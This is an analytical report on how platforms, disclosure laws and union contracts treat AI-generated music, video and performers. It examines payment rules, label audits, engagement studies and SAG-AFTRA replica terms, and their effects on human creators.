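Popular AI-only channels earn their operators a lot but receive a small share of YouTube's payments. Kapwing examined the top 100 YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found 278 that published only AI videos. It estimated that they earned about $117 million a year in total, or an average of $420,000 each. YouTube said in 2025 that it had paid out $100 billion over four years, so these channels would have received about half a percent of a year's payments. The true AI share is higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller channels and those that mix AI videos with others.

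Under the new music rule, YouTube will still pay for hybrid tracks, which combine AI with human work, but it isn't clear which tracks qualify. Xania Monet's lyrics, for example, come from a person, but much of the performance comes from AI. An operator could also add a few seconds of real guitar to a generated song to qualify. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects more questions about what counts as AI-generated. The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music* leaves open whether tracks that lose subscription money can still earn advertising revenue.

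Human musicians will gain very little if AI tracks receive as small a share of paid plays on YouTube as they seem to on Deezer.

Deezer has done more to limit recommendations of AI music than payments for it. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations, and it keeps them out of the playlists its staff compile. According to Belfiore, it plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026, and it will delete tracks that it links to fraud or that nobody has played for months. But it hasn't decided whether to stop paying for genuine plays of AI tracks.

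AI tracks still get few plays on Deezer, but it isn't clear how much of that is because Deezer keeps them out of recommendations and how much is because of listeners' tastes. Deezer could find out by recommending a random sample of them and comparing their plays with those of the other AI tracks.

Tidal banned AI music in November 2026, and Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, did so in January. A ban is simpler to explain than a payment rule, but enforcing it depends just as much on recognising AI work.

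### What a platform gains from AI

AI-generated content is cheap and fills gaps, such as the hours when no human host wants to sell or the niche searches that nobody has taken a photograph for. A platform gains even more if it owns the persona, because it doesn't have to share the revenue.

In the earlier example, if a creator's 55% share of advertising revenue comes to $2 per thousand views, advertisers are paying about $3.64. Viewers watch her videos 200 times for every 1,000 recommendations, which leaves YouTube with about 33 cents. If YouTube ran its own AI character and viewers watched it only 150 times, YouTube would keep all the advertising revenue, about 55 cents. The character would earn YouTube more than she does if viewers watched it more than 90 times, which is less than half as often as they watch her. This ignores the cost of making the videos and the possibility that bored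 viewers would leave.

If somebody else owns the AI persona, YouTube would keep only 25 cents from the persona's 150 views, so it would do better to recommend the human. A platform can therefore have good commercial reasons to restrict other people's AI videos while developing its own.

Several platforms already supply the AI themselves, including Audible with Virtual Voice, JD.com with its free AI hosts and Baidu with its replica of Luo Yonghao. Meta launched AI characters with celebrities' faces in 2023 and dropped them within a year. In January 2025 it deleted other AI profiles it had created after users discovered them and complained, but that September it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos. Mercante describes how YouTube is adding AI editing tools for human creators while cutting payments for fully AI work.

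The main argument against all this is that the people whose work attracts the audience may leave. Chaimanowong (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* to argue that unregulated AI use can harm the platform itself by distorting its mix of content. Two events in China in early 2023 give some evidence of how human creators respond.

### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

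On 6 March 2023 Lofter, a Chinese site for sharing art, writing and photography, launched a tool that generated profile pictures from written descriptions. Artists objected, and Lofter said it had not trained the tool on their work. It restricted the tool the next day and withdrew it a day later. Graffiti Kingdom, a site for illustrators, had already banned AI-generated art on 22 February. It said it would review earlier uploads and threatened to punish anyone who broke the rule.

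The change reached everyone on each site at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Fu and colleagues instead compared people at the same point in their membership. For example, they compared the uploads of artists who had joined Lofter a year before the launch, in the months after it, with those of artists who had joined three to seven months earlier, when they too had been members for a year. The earlier artists had reached that point before the tool existed. The study covers about 140,000 people on Lofter and 24,000 on Graffiti Kingdom.

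The size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it.

| Change in uploads | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofter, main method | −9% | −16% | −16% |
| Lofter, alternative method | −23% | −45% | −44% |
| Graffiti Kingdom, main method | +1.7% | +1.5% | +0.6% (could be chance) |
| Graffiti Kingdom, alternative method | +19% | +13% | −7% (could be chance) |

Most people on these sites post nothing in a given month, so the main method adds one to everybody's count before calculating the change. That makes percentage changes look smaller. If someone's average falls from 1 upload a month to 0.5, the real drop is 50%, but adding one turns it into a drop from 2 to 1.5, or 25%. The alternative method compares average uploads directly, which gives more weight to people who post a lot. The second-month increases on Graffiti Kingdom are only weakly significant under both methods.

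The fall on Lofter is well established, and around 15% is probably a cautious estimate of its size. The increase on Graffiti Kingdom is less certain. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, reports that it lasted about two months. But when the researchers followed people for six months, with a slightly different comparison group, uploads were still about 3% higher at the end. Any increase is notable because the ban removed the uploads of people who posted AI art.

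On Lofter, popular creators, those who also posted on other sites, and those who disliked AI cut back the most. Losing popular creators probably harms a platform more than the upload figures show, because they draw the audience. Creators who are active elsewhere can also move their work easily.

Fu and colleagues conclude that artists reacted to what the decision implied about their future on the site. The best evidence is that uploads stayed lower for at least six months, even though Lofter withdrew its tool after two days and it could no longer compete with artists. The researchers also used a language model to sort artists' complaints, and only 7% were about the tool itself. The rest expressed wider worries, especially that AI would replace artists, that its work was poor and that it infringed copyright.

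The complaints are weaker evidence than they seem, because some people may have been reacting to AI in general rather than to Lofter. Image generators were improving quickly that winter, and illustrators on Pixiv were already posting less. But uploads on Lofter fell abruptly in the month of the launch, which a gradual trend wouldn't cause, and a general slump among artists wouldn't explain the increase on Graffiti Kingdom.

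Artists may also have feared that Lofter would copy their work despite its denial. A similar case at the art site DeviantArt points that way. When DeviantArt launched its own AI generator in November 2022, it made members' art available for training by default. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works than craft artists did. On either explanation, Lofter lost work because its artists stopped trusting it.

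Stricter rules may also help attract newcomers. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that the number of new creators on Pixiv recovered after the site tightened its AI rules in May 2023. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the rules caused the recovery.

These are all art sites, where many people post for pleasure and can stop without losing much. A full-time YouTuber who objects to AI videos would lose her income by leaving, so large video platforms probably face less risk of a creator exodus than Lofter did.

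### When detection goes wrong

Every rule that treats AI work differently needs a way to recognise it, and even rare mistakes can hurt human creators. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 human tracks a day, roughly as many as AI tracks. If its software wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000, it would flag about 90 a day, or almost 33,000 a year. Deezer did not give an error rate in its October announcement.

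When Deezer wrongly flags a musician as AI, it labels them as AI and drops them from its recommendations. Once the new search filter arrives, listeners who turn it on won't find them. Under YouTube's rule, a musician flagged by mistake would lose subscription income. The Chinese narrator Shen Anyu has already had his real voice mistaken for AI.

Human judges make such mistakes too. In 2022, the moderators of a Reddit art forum mistook the work of an illustrator named Moran for AI, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. They refused to change their minds, because that would mean "online trolls get to dictate the state of the community". They also worried that AI pictures would fill the forum if allowed. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that people posted fewer openly AI-made images after August 2022, but that accusations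 of using AI began months later and may not have declined as much. Commenters were very hostile to the images they suspected, some of which were presumably made by hand.

Platforms also miss AI work. Deezer can detect music from the most widely used generators, but it needs examples from a new generator to recognise its music reliably. It reports progress on detecting music from unfamiliar tools. Listeners are unlikely to catch what platforms miss. In a November 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one human song couldn't tell them apart. Guessing at random would identify the human song a third of the time, so either many people answered that they didn't know or the AI songs sounded more human than the real one.

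An AI act that passes as human gets the recommendations and payments meant for people. The Velvet Sundown built a large audience on Spotify before its creators described it as an AI project in its Spotify biography on 6 July 2025, according to eMarketer's *YouTube’s new rules favor original creators over AI-generated filler*.

Platforms often ask creators to label AI work themselves, partly because detection is unreliable. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) compares such a policy with leaving detection entirely to the platform. Honest labelling still depends on detection. Suppose a video earns $100 without a label and $70 with one, and the platform catches 20% of unlabelled AI videos and refuses to pay for them. An operator who hides the AI earns $80 on average, so hiding it is more profitable unless the platform also charges a penalty of more than $50 for each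 video it catches. If the platform caught half of them, hiding the AI would earn only $50 on average, and the operator would do better to use the label even without a penalty.

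## Do disclosure rules protect human creators?

Disclosure rules probably help human performers a little in visual advertising, because people click less on ads they know are AI-generated. The rules help voice actors much less, since their clients already know when they are buying synthetic speech. Audits also show that a lot of AI content is still unlabeled, even on platforms that promise to label it.

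### Why a label could be worth money

Human performers can charge more than AI sellers for being human only if buyers know who is human. Suppose a fan would pay $60 for a personal video message from a real performer and $40 for an AI-generated one, and half of the sellers are AI. If he can't tell them apart but knows the odds, any message is worth $50 to him. The real performers lose $10 a message and the AI operators gain $10. If some of the AI sellers are labelled, an unlabelled message is more likely to come from a human, so he will pay more for it.

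| Share of AI sellers with a label (invented market) | What an unlabelled message is worth |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50 |
| 33% | $52 |
| 61% | $54 |
| 90% | $58 |
| 100% | $60 |

Human performers lose little if a few AI sellers escape the label, but a label that reaches only a third of those sellers recovers just $2 of the lost $10. The example also assumes that the fan prefers a person. In the computer games experiment, buyers would pay almost the same amount whether or not they were told who had designed the game. In a market like that, every row would show about the same price.

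### What the rules require

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers it | Penalty | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York advertising law | A business advertising its goods or services | It knows the ad shows a computer-made human performer who isn't recognisable as a real person | $1,000, then $5,000 for later violations | In force since 9 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, hidden marks | Companies that supply AI generators | Any synthetic audio, image, video or text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for generators already on sale |
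| EU AI Act, visible notice | People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake | Realistic AI media that would pass as genuine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Companies that supply AI generators | AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| China's livestream commerce measures | Livestream sellers | An AI host | | Released 7 January 2026 |
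| China's draft on virtual humans | Providers, users and platforms | Any virtual human on display | Fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan | Draft, comments closed 6 May 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on testimonials | Advertisers | An invented customer testimonial, which the rule bans | Well above New York's | In force |

The New York row follows the text in the New York State Senate's *Section 396-B Advertisements* (2025). The EU duties come from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the dates from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the fines from FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) and *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) describe the Chinese rules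 already issued.

New York was the only American state with a law of this kind in the summer of 2026, although California was considering one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the New York law's biggest supporter. Governor Kathy Hochul said the law "respects our creative workforce" (Huamani 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*). But the bill's official justification was to help viewers tell fact from fiction, according to the law firm MSK.

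New York's synthetic performer law covers the commissioned product videos in which AI "customers" have started to replace paid performers, but it leaves out many other creators. It exempts audio advertisements, so a radio advertiser can use a synthetic voice without telling anyone. Its definition of a synthetic performer excludes recognisable real people, so an advertiser can use a replica of a star without disclosing it. Law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) argues that the duty falls mainly on the brand. A persona operator who promotes another company's product for a commission might therefore escape it.

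The EU's rule on visible notices is broader. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, a "deepfake" can resemble any person who "can plausibly exist", whereas the word usually means a fake of a real person. A photorealistic invented persona such as Aitana López would probably count. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt, but an agency that earns money from a character presumably isn't.

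The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave companies with generators already on the market four extra months to add hidden marks. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay did not apply to visible notices on deepfakes. Content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so operators can leave older videos unchanged.

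China's livestream measures require sellers to label AI hosts clearly and keep reminding viewers that the host is AI-generated. China's general labelling rules also penalize marking human-made content as AI-generated, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* It is unclear whether those penalties would help someone like Shen Anyu, the narrator whose real voice platforms mistook for AI.

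China's draft rules on virtual humans, published on 3 April 2026, would go further. They would require a prominent "digital human" label to stay on screen throughout (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, 2026). They would also require consent before anyone uses a person's face or voice to make such a character (Li, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as under review in July 2026, and there is no clear sign that the regulator has adopted it since.

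If it does, the sign could work against some human entertainers. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) quotes a definition that includes characters "driven by real humans or computation". A VTuber who performs live behind an animated face would seem to need the same sign as a character run by a language model. Viewers would learn that the body was artificial but not whether a person was performing.

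The American rule on testimonials bans invented customers outright, so labeling an AI "customer" as AI doesn't make it lawful. This prohibits one use of AI personas, but the rule is about whether the customer is real, so a human performer who pretends to have used a product would presumably break it too.

### How often does AI content carry a label?

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent audit, in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label from the platform. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. These were mostly political and news posts, so rates for influencers and advertisements may differ.

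Their second test is closer to the creator economy. They used ten AI tools to generate a realistic person walking down a street, then uploaded the results to the four platforms.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files already carried hidden marks that free tools could read. TikTok, for example, missed both the image and the video from OpenAI's tools, although each carried several marks. So the additional marking required of AI companies by the December deadline will achieve little unless platforms also read the marks, which the AI Act doesn't require them to do. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but it lists labels as only one way to do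 so.

Platforms also removed most of the hidden marks from the files after upload, so someone who downloads a labelled AI video and posts it elsewhere may unintentionally lose the label. On Instagram, only 60% of labels were visible without opening the post's description.

Labelling seems to have improved. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a 2025 audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 58% of AI content on TikTok had no label in one round of data collection and 41% in another, and that creators had added all but one of the labels. In the 2026 audit, creators added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. Earlier in 2026, the publication Indicator ran an upload test in which Instagram labelled just 14% of AI posts. That test used fewer AI tools, so only part of the rise to 82% may be real progress.

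No fine under the New York law or the AI Act's labelling rules seems to be public yet, though neither has applied for long. As of 31 August, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against the New York law and no guidance on it from the state's attorney general. The firm thinks advertisers could challenge the law as compelled speech, and the White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

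### Do people react to labels?

Labelling an ad as AI-made can greatly reduce its clicks. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* summarises a study in which fully AI-generated ads got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but telling people that AI had made an ad cut clicks by 31.5%. If a human-made ad got 100 clicks, the AI version would get 119 without a label but only about 82 with one. Both percentages are probably upper limits, since the study's abstract, on the site of the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2025), gives the reduction as "up to" 31.5%, and they may not come from the same ads.

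Advertisers have good reason to avoid that loss. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad displays, found that AI-generated images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. Suppose an unlabelled AI ad would earn a brand $20,000 and the label cuts that by 31.5%. Disclosure would cost the brand $6,300, more than New York's $5,000 fine for a repeat violation, even if the state caught every violation. The law doesn't specify whether each ad or each showing counts as a violation, so a large campaign might incur many fines, but a small one risks little.

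Disclosure can also reduce engagement with AI influencers. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* (Wang, Jung and Bapna, 2025) reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Revealing that an influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched for three seconds, especially when the character looked very human. A follow-up experiment suggested that people felt let down because the character wasn't what they had expected. But the effect reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. If that holds generally, labels will protect human influencers less as audiences get used to AI ones.

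On TikTok the loss is much smaller. Carney and two colleagues at the University of Southern California studied posts before and after TikTok began to require disclosure, and ran eight experiments. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that disclosed AI got 7% to 8% fewer likes. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker feeling of connection with the creator, partly because people assume that less effort went into the post. Getting 8% fewer likes is a small disadvantage for an operator who can produce 20 videos in the time a person needs to film one.

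In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used difference-in-differences to compare projects that mentioned AI with those that didn't. After the change, AI projects raised 39.8% less and had 23.9% fewer backers, which implies that the average backer gave about a fifth less. Opinion of AI may also have been worsening, and the comparison would count that as an effect of the rule.

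The people who lost money on Kickstarter were human creators who used AI. Their losses were larger when projects relied more on AI, though detailed and credible explanations reduced them. Two online experiments in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 325 and 371 participants, had similar results. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, engagement fell most for fully generated content and less for enhanced content, and the effect was strongest for emotional posts.

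Most creators now use AI somewhere in their work, so a rule covering every use would penalise many of the people it is supposed to protect. New York's law mostly avoids this because it covers only AI-generated performers, not AI-written headlines or AI-assisted edits.

Some studies find that AI labels have no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read a message about one of four public policies. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, though creators chose which posts to label.

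The results are easier to reconcile if labels matter mostly when the person behind the content is part of its appeal. The quality of an argument about drug imports doesn't depend on who wrote it, but someone who follows an influencer may feel misled on learning that she is synthetic.

### Can labels make unlabelled AI more believable?

If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may assume that unlabeled content is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each user judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the posts had AI-generated or altered images. One group saw no labels, and two groups saw labels on three of those six images.

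Labels made the AI images less believable by about 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect, and made the unlabelled images more believable by about a fifth of that. If only a third of AI images carry a label, as in the 2026 audit of news-related deepfakes, the increase in believability for unlabelled ones would cancel about 40% of the effect on labelled ones. The actual figure could differ, because the experiment labelled half of the AI images and used mostly political pictures.

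This side effect partly helps human creators, since their unlabelled work also becomes more believable. But it also helps operators who hide their use of AI. In the video message example, a fan who assumes every unlabelled seller is human would pay each of them $60, so the hidden AI sellers would collect the full premium for human work.

Without labels, human novelists can lose readers' trust even if they never used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, describes Amazon as a place where readers can suspect any book because nobody can check who wrote it.

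Wrong labels may be worse still. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when a label contradicted a face's true source, people's responses matched the label more than the truth. A platform that wrongly marks a real performer as AI could therefore put off viewers who would otherwise have noticed nothing unusual.

### Do informed audiences lead to more work for people?

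The main weakness of labels as protection for workers is that the audience often isn't the buyer. A company that replaces a voice actor on its phone menu with a synthetic voice already knows what it has bought, and a notice to callers would bring the actor back only if enough of them complained or hung up. Fans, however, are the buyers, so a fan who learns that a character is AI can spend the money elsewhere.

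Even in advertising, the studies measure how people respond to labelled AI, not whether brands then hire humans. A brand could accept fewer clicks because the AI ad costs less, switch to a cartoon that needs no notice under New York's law, or drop people from its ads altogether. Nobody seems to have measured which is most common.

Defenders of AI labels can reply that a separate market for human work can't form unless buyers can recognise it. That is a good argument for some reliable signal, but a "human-made" mark could also provide one. Human performers want buyers to know that they are human, while many AI operators want to avoid the subject, so a rule that relies on operators to disclose will always be hard to enforce. A "human-made" mark would rely on the people who benefit from it. Somebody would still need to check it, because an AI operator could falsely claim to be human, and its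 effect on how people see unmarked work is untested.

Researchers could use New York's law to test whether labels lead to more work for performers. They could compare bookings of on-camera performers for local advertisements in New York and a neighbouring state, before and after June 2026. They would have to leave out national campaigns, since the same version of an ad often runs in both states.

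## What have performers won through unions, contracts and courts?

Unionised performers in the United States have won a say over digital copies of themselves, and minimum pay when an employer uses one. They have won much less protection against synthetic voices and faces that don't resemble a real person. Influencers, adult creators and most freelance voice actors depend on their own contracts and on lawsuits, which have produced few known payments.

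### Who can bargain

A union needs an employer that loses money when the union's members stop working. The agreement for American video game performers covers nine named companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney Character Voices, according to TRT World. The big film studios negotiate together through the AMPTP.

An influencer may work for 30 brands in a year, and an adult creator sells to thousands of fans. Neither has an employer to strike against, and the person who copies them may be anonymous. American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, and self-employed people who agree on a common price risk breaking competition law.

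A voice actor might record a game under a union contract one day and a training video for a private client the next, with no AI terms for the second job unless she negotiated them herself. Since 2021, SAG-AFTRA has let influencers bring sponsored posts under a union contract, which can help them qualify for its health plan, but each influencer still negotiates the fee alone.

### The video game strike

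The previous game contract was due to expire in November 2022. The two sides extended it month by month until SAG-AFTRA called a strike in July 2024, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech* (2025). The strike lasted 320 days and was solely about AI, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* (2025). The strike hurt the industry less than the 2023 film strike because the old contract exempted many existing games. Still, Riot Games released new character outfits for League of Legends without new voice lines, and the Japanese developer Hideo Kojima said the strike would delay his game OD. In July 2025, 95% of voting members approved a new agreement.

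An employer now needs a performer's separately signed written consent to use a digital replica, based on a reasonably specific description of the use that states whether the replica will generate speech live during play. The employer usually can't ask for consent to future games when it first hires someone, though franchises are an exception. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes this limit as protection against pressure to sign away rights before the job starts. The employer must also report which characters used the replica and how it calculated the pay within 90 days of a game's release.

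A strike suspends consent, so a studio can't use a striking actor's replica to make new material for a game the strike covers. But the studio can keep using a replica that already generates speech live inside a game.

Pay depends on how much the replica speaks. A line counts as ten words on average, and the performer earns one session fee, the union minimum for a four-hour recording, for every 300 lines. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table* puts that fee at $1,102, and rises of 3% in November 2025 and November 2026 brought it to about $1,169. Suppose a studio uses an actor's replica to produce 900 new lines, or about 9,000 words. The minimum payment is:

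900 ÷ 300 × $1,169 = $3,507

The minimum payment for live speech is 7.5 times the session fee, or about $8,768, the same as for 2,250 ordinary lines. The union dropped its demand that this be paid every year. If a million players each heard 1,000 words from the character, the actor would earn less than a cent per thousand words, compared with about $390 under the line-by-line rule. Game companies will probably use replicas most for companions that talk without a script, so this may become the agreement's most expensive concession for performers.

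The employers also wanted to buy unlimited replica dialogue for three years at six times the session fee. SAG-AFTRA objected in its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) that studios would offer this deal only when they needed more than six sessions' worth of material. A lead actor whose replica did 40 sessions of work would earn about $46,800 if paid by the line but only $7,000 from the buyout. The employers appear to have dropped the idea a week later in their final offer, which the union published as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025).

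### Voices that resemble nobody

Controlling a replica doesn't protect a performer from a studio that invents a voice instead. The game agreement's rules on consent and pay apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. For other uses of generative AI in place of performers, employers acknowledged only that the practice could affect jobs, and accepted no duty to notify the union, pay anyone or limit it.

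At the ElevenLabs list price, a stock synthetic voice could read the same 900 lines for about $3.40, roughly a thousandth of the $3,507 that the actor's replica would cost. A studio that wants a familiar character back will probably pay for the replica, since that is a small sum for a large game company. It has less reason to pay for one to voice a shopkeeper with six lines, and many actors get work from small parts like that.

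The boundary between a copy and an invented voice is also uncertain. The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out in *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) that the agreement doesn't clearly define "objectively identifiable". The agreement covers replicas made by prompting an AI system with the performer's name, but the union failed to get the same coverage for prompts that name only the character. A studio could therefore ask for the voice of a character it owns and argue that it never asked for the actor's. If a performer has licensed a replica to an outside company, a studio that gets it from that company doesn't have to bargain with the performer.

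Even a licensed replica can take work from someone else. In May 2025 Fortnite introduced an AI Darth Vader with the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's consent. According to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *SAG-AFTRA Reaches ‘Tentative Agreement’ With Video Game Companies Over AI Protections*, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint alleging that Epic Games' subsidiary had used AI voices to replace union work without notice or bargaining. Human actors had previously earned money imitating Jones in games, and his family's consent did nothing to protect them.

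### What producers pay for a synthetic performer

Advertisers went further in their 2025 contract with SAG-AFTRA, which took effect without a strike (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*). The advertisers' negotiators, Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), explain in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* that a producer who puts a synthetic performer in an advertisement with at least one human principal on camera must pay 1.5 session fees. The producer also owes the benefit contributions and any fees for continued use that a human would have earned. Their summary doesn't specify who receives the session fees in place of a performer.

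An advertisement with two human actors therefore costs two session fees, while one with a human and a synthetic performer costs two and a half, so replacing one of the actors doesn't save money on performers' pay. But if every performer is synthetic, the producer only has to negotiate in good faith over what contribution, "if any", to make to the union's benefit plans, which gives a brand that wants to save money a reason to replace both actors.

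SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek something similar from the film studios in 2026. Under the proposal, known as the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a production using a synthetic performer would pay the equivalent of a human's wages into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said it was a nonstarter because using such performers was still hypothetical for them.

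The studios agreed instead to favour human performers strongly. They said they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer has to notify the union, bargain and show that the synthetic offers more than a digital replica of a real actor could. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than a human performer's fee in arbitration, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

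Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that replicas and synthetics can do much the same things, so few producers will be able to show the extra value. He expected the process to take about a month, which is inconvenient for a production with a fixed schedule. But the two sides left the key phrase undefined, so much will depend on the first arbitrators' decisions. An automatic payment would have been easier to enforce, though a rich studio could have just paid it. The agreement's definition of a synthetic also excludes characters with a human voice, so a studio may be able to avoid the rule by hiring a voice actor for an AI-generated body.

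Members approved the film and television agreement with 91.4% in favour on a turnout of 19.3%, according to Screen Daily (2026). The table shows what the union's main contracts provide in each situation.

| SAG-AFTRA contract | Copy of an identifiable performer | Invented performer who resembles nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Video games (2025) | Consent, minimum pay and a usage report | Employers acknowledge a possible effect on jobs |
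| Advertisements (2025) | Consent, 1.5 session fees and fees for use | Same fees if a human principal is on camera, otherwise talks about benefit contributions |
| Television animation (2025) | Protection even if the copy doesn't sound like the actor's natural voice | Employers accept that "voice actors" means humans |
| Film and television (2026) | Consent, and minimum pay even for replicas the studio didn't make | Notice, bargaining, a test of extra value and possible damages |

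The animation terms come from SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). They define "voice actors" as human, which stops a producer from claiming that software fills a voice actor's job but doesn't oblige anyone to hire a voice actor.

### Britain and Germany

Equity, the British performers' union, has focused on the scans that producers use to make replicas. In December 2025 it asked members in film and television whether they would refuse scanning on set to win AI protections. About 75% voted, and about 99% of those said they would. The vote put pressure on Pact, the producers' association, but it was only indicative, so it did not legally protect members who lost a job for refusing a scan.

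Refusing to be scanned may become a weaker threat. The Association of Talent Agents describes replicas that studios make from a film's ordinary footage without scanning anyone. The American agreement now explicitly covers such replicas. A boycott of scanning also wouldn't stop a producer from using a synthetic face that belongs to no real person.

In Germany the actors' union BFFS has negotiated with film producers on consent rules for replicas. German dubbing actors, many of them freelancers, tried a boycott in early 2026. Their association, VDS, objected to a Netflix contract that let the company train AI on their recordings, and Netflix warned that it might release programmes with subtitles instead. Such a boycott has limited power because viewers can still watch undubbed programmes.

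### Contracts and laws for people without a union

NAVA, the voice actors' association, publishes a free contract rider that forbids clients from making a synthetic voice from an actor's recordings without further permission. Actors can sue a client who violates the rider, but at their own expense, and a client who dislikes it can hire someone else. Influencers face the same problem when they refuse to give a brand permanent rights to their videos.

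According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025), California's AB 2602 can void a contract clause that lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. It does so only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. The law suits freelancers well because many sign without advice, but it doesn't protect an actor who accepts $500 for a clause that describes precisely how the client will replace her.

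Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised simulation as well as direct copying. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Victims could sue people who make or publish unauthorised copies, and platforms would have to remove them after a complaint. The bill would limit licences granted by living adults to ten years, which could help the many voice actors who now sign away their rights permanently.

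Congress ended 2025 without passing the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027. Like the game agreement, the bill covers only copies of identifiable people, so it would not restrict an agency's use of an invented influencer unless the character looked or sounded like a real person.

The declaration by 729 Voice and other Chinese dubbers showed that collective protest can work without a law or a union if the people who publish the copies care about their reputation. Such protests probably work best for actors whom audiences already recognise.

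### Lawsuits over copied voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings to clients on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. They later found what they recognised as their own voices on sale from Lovo, an AI voice company, and sued the company.

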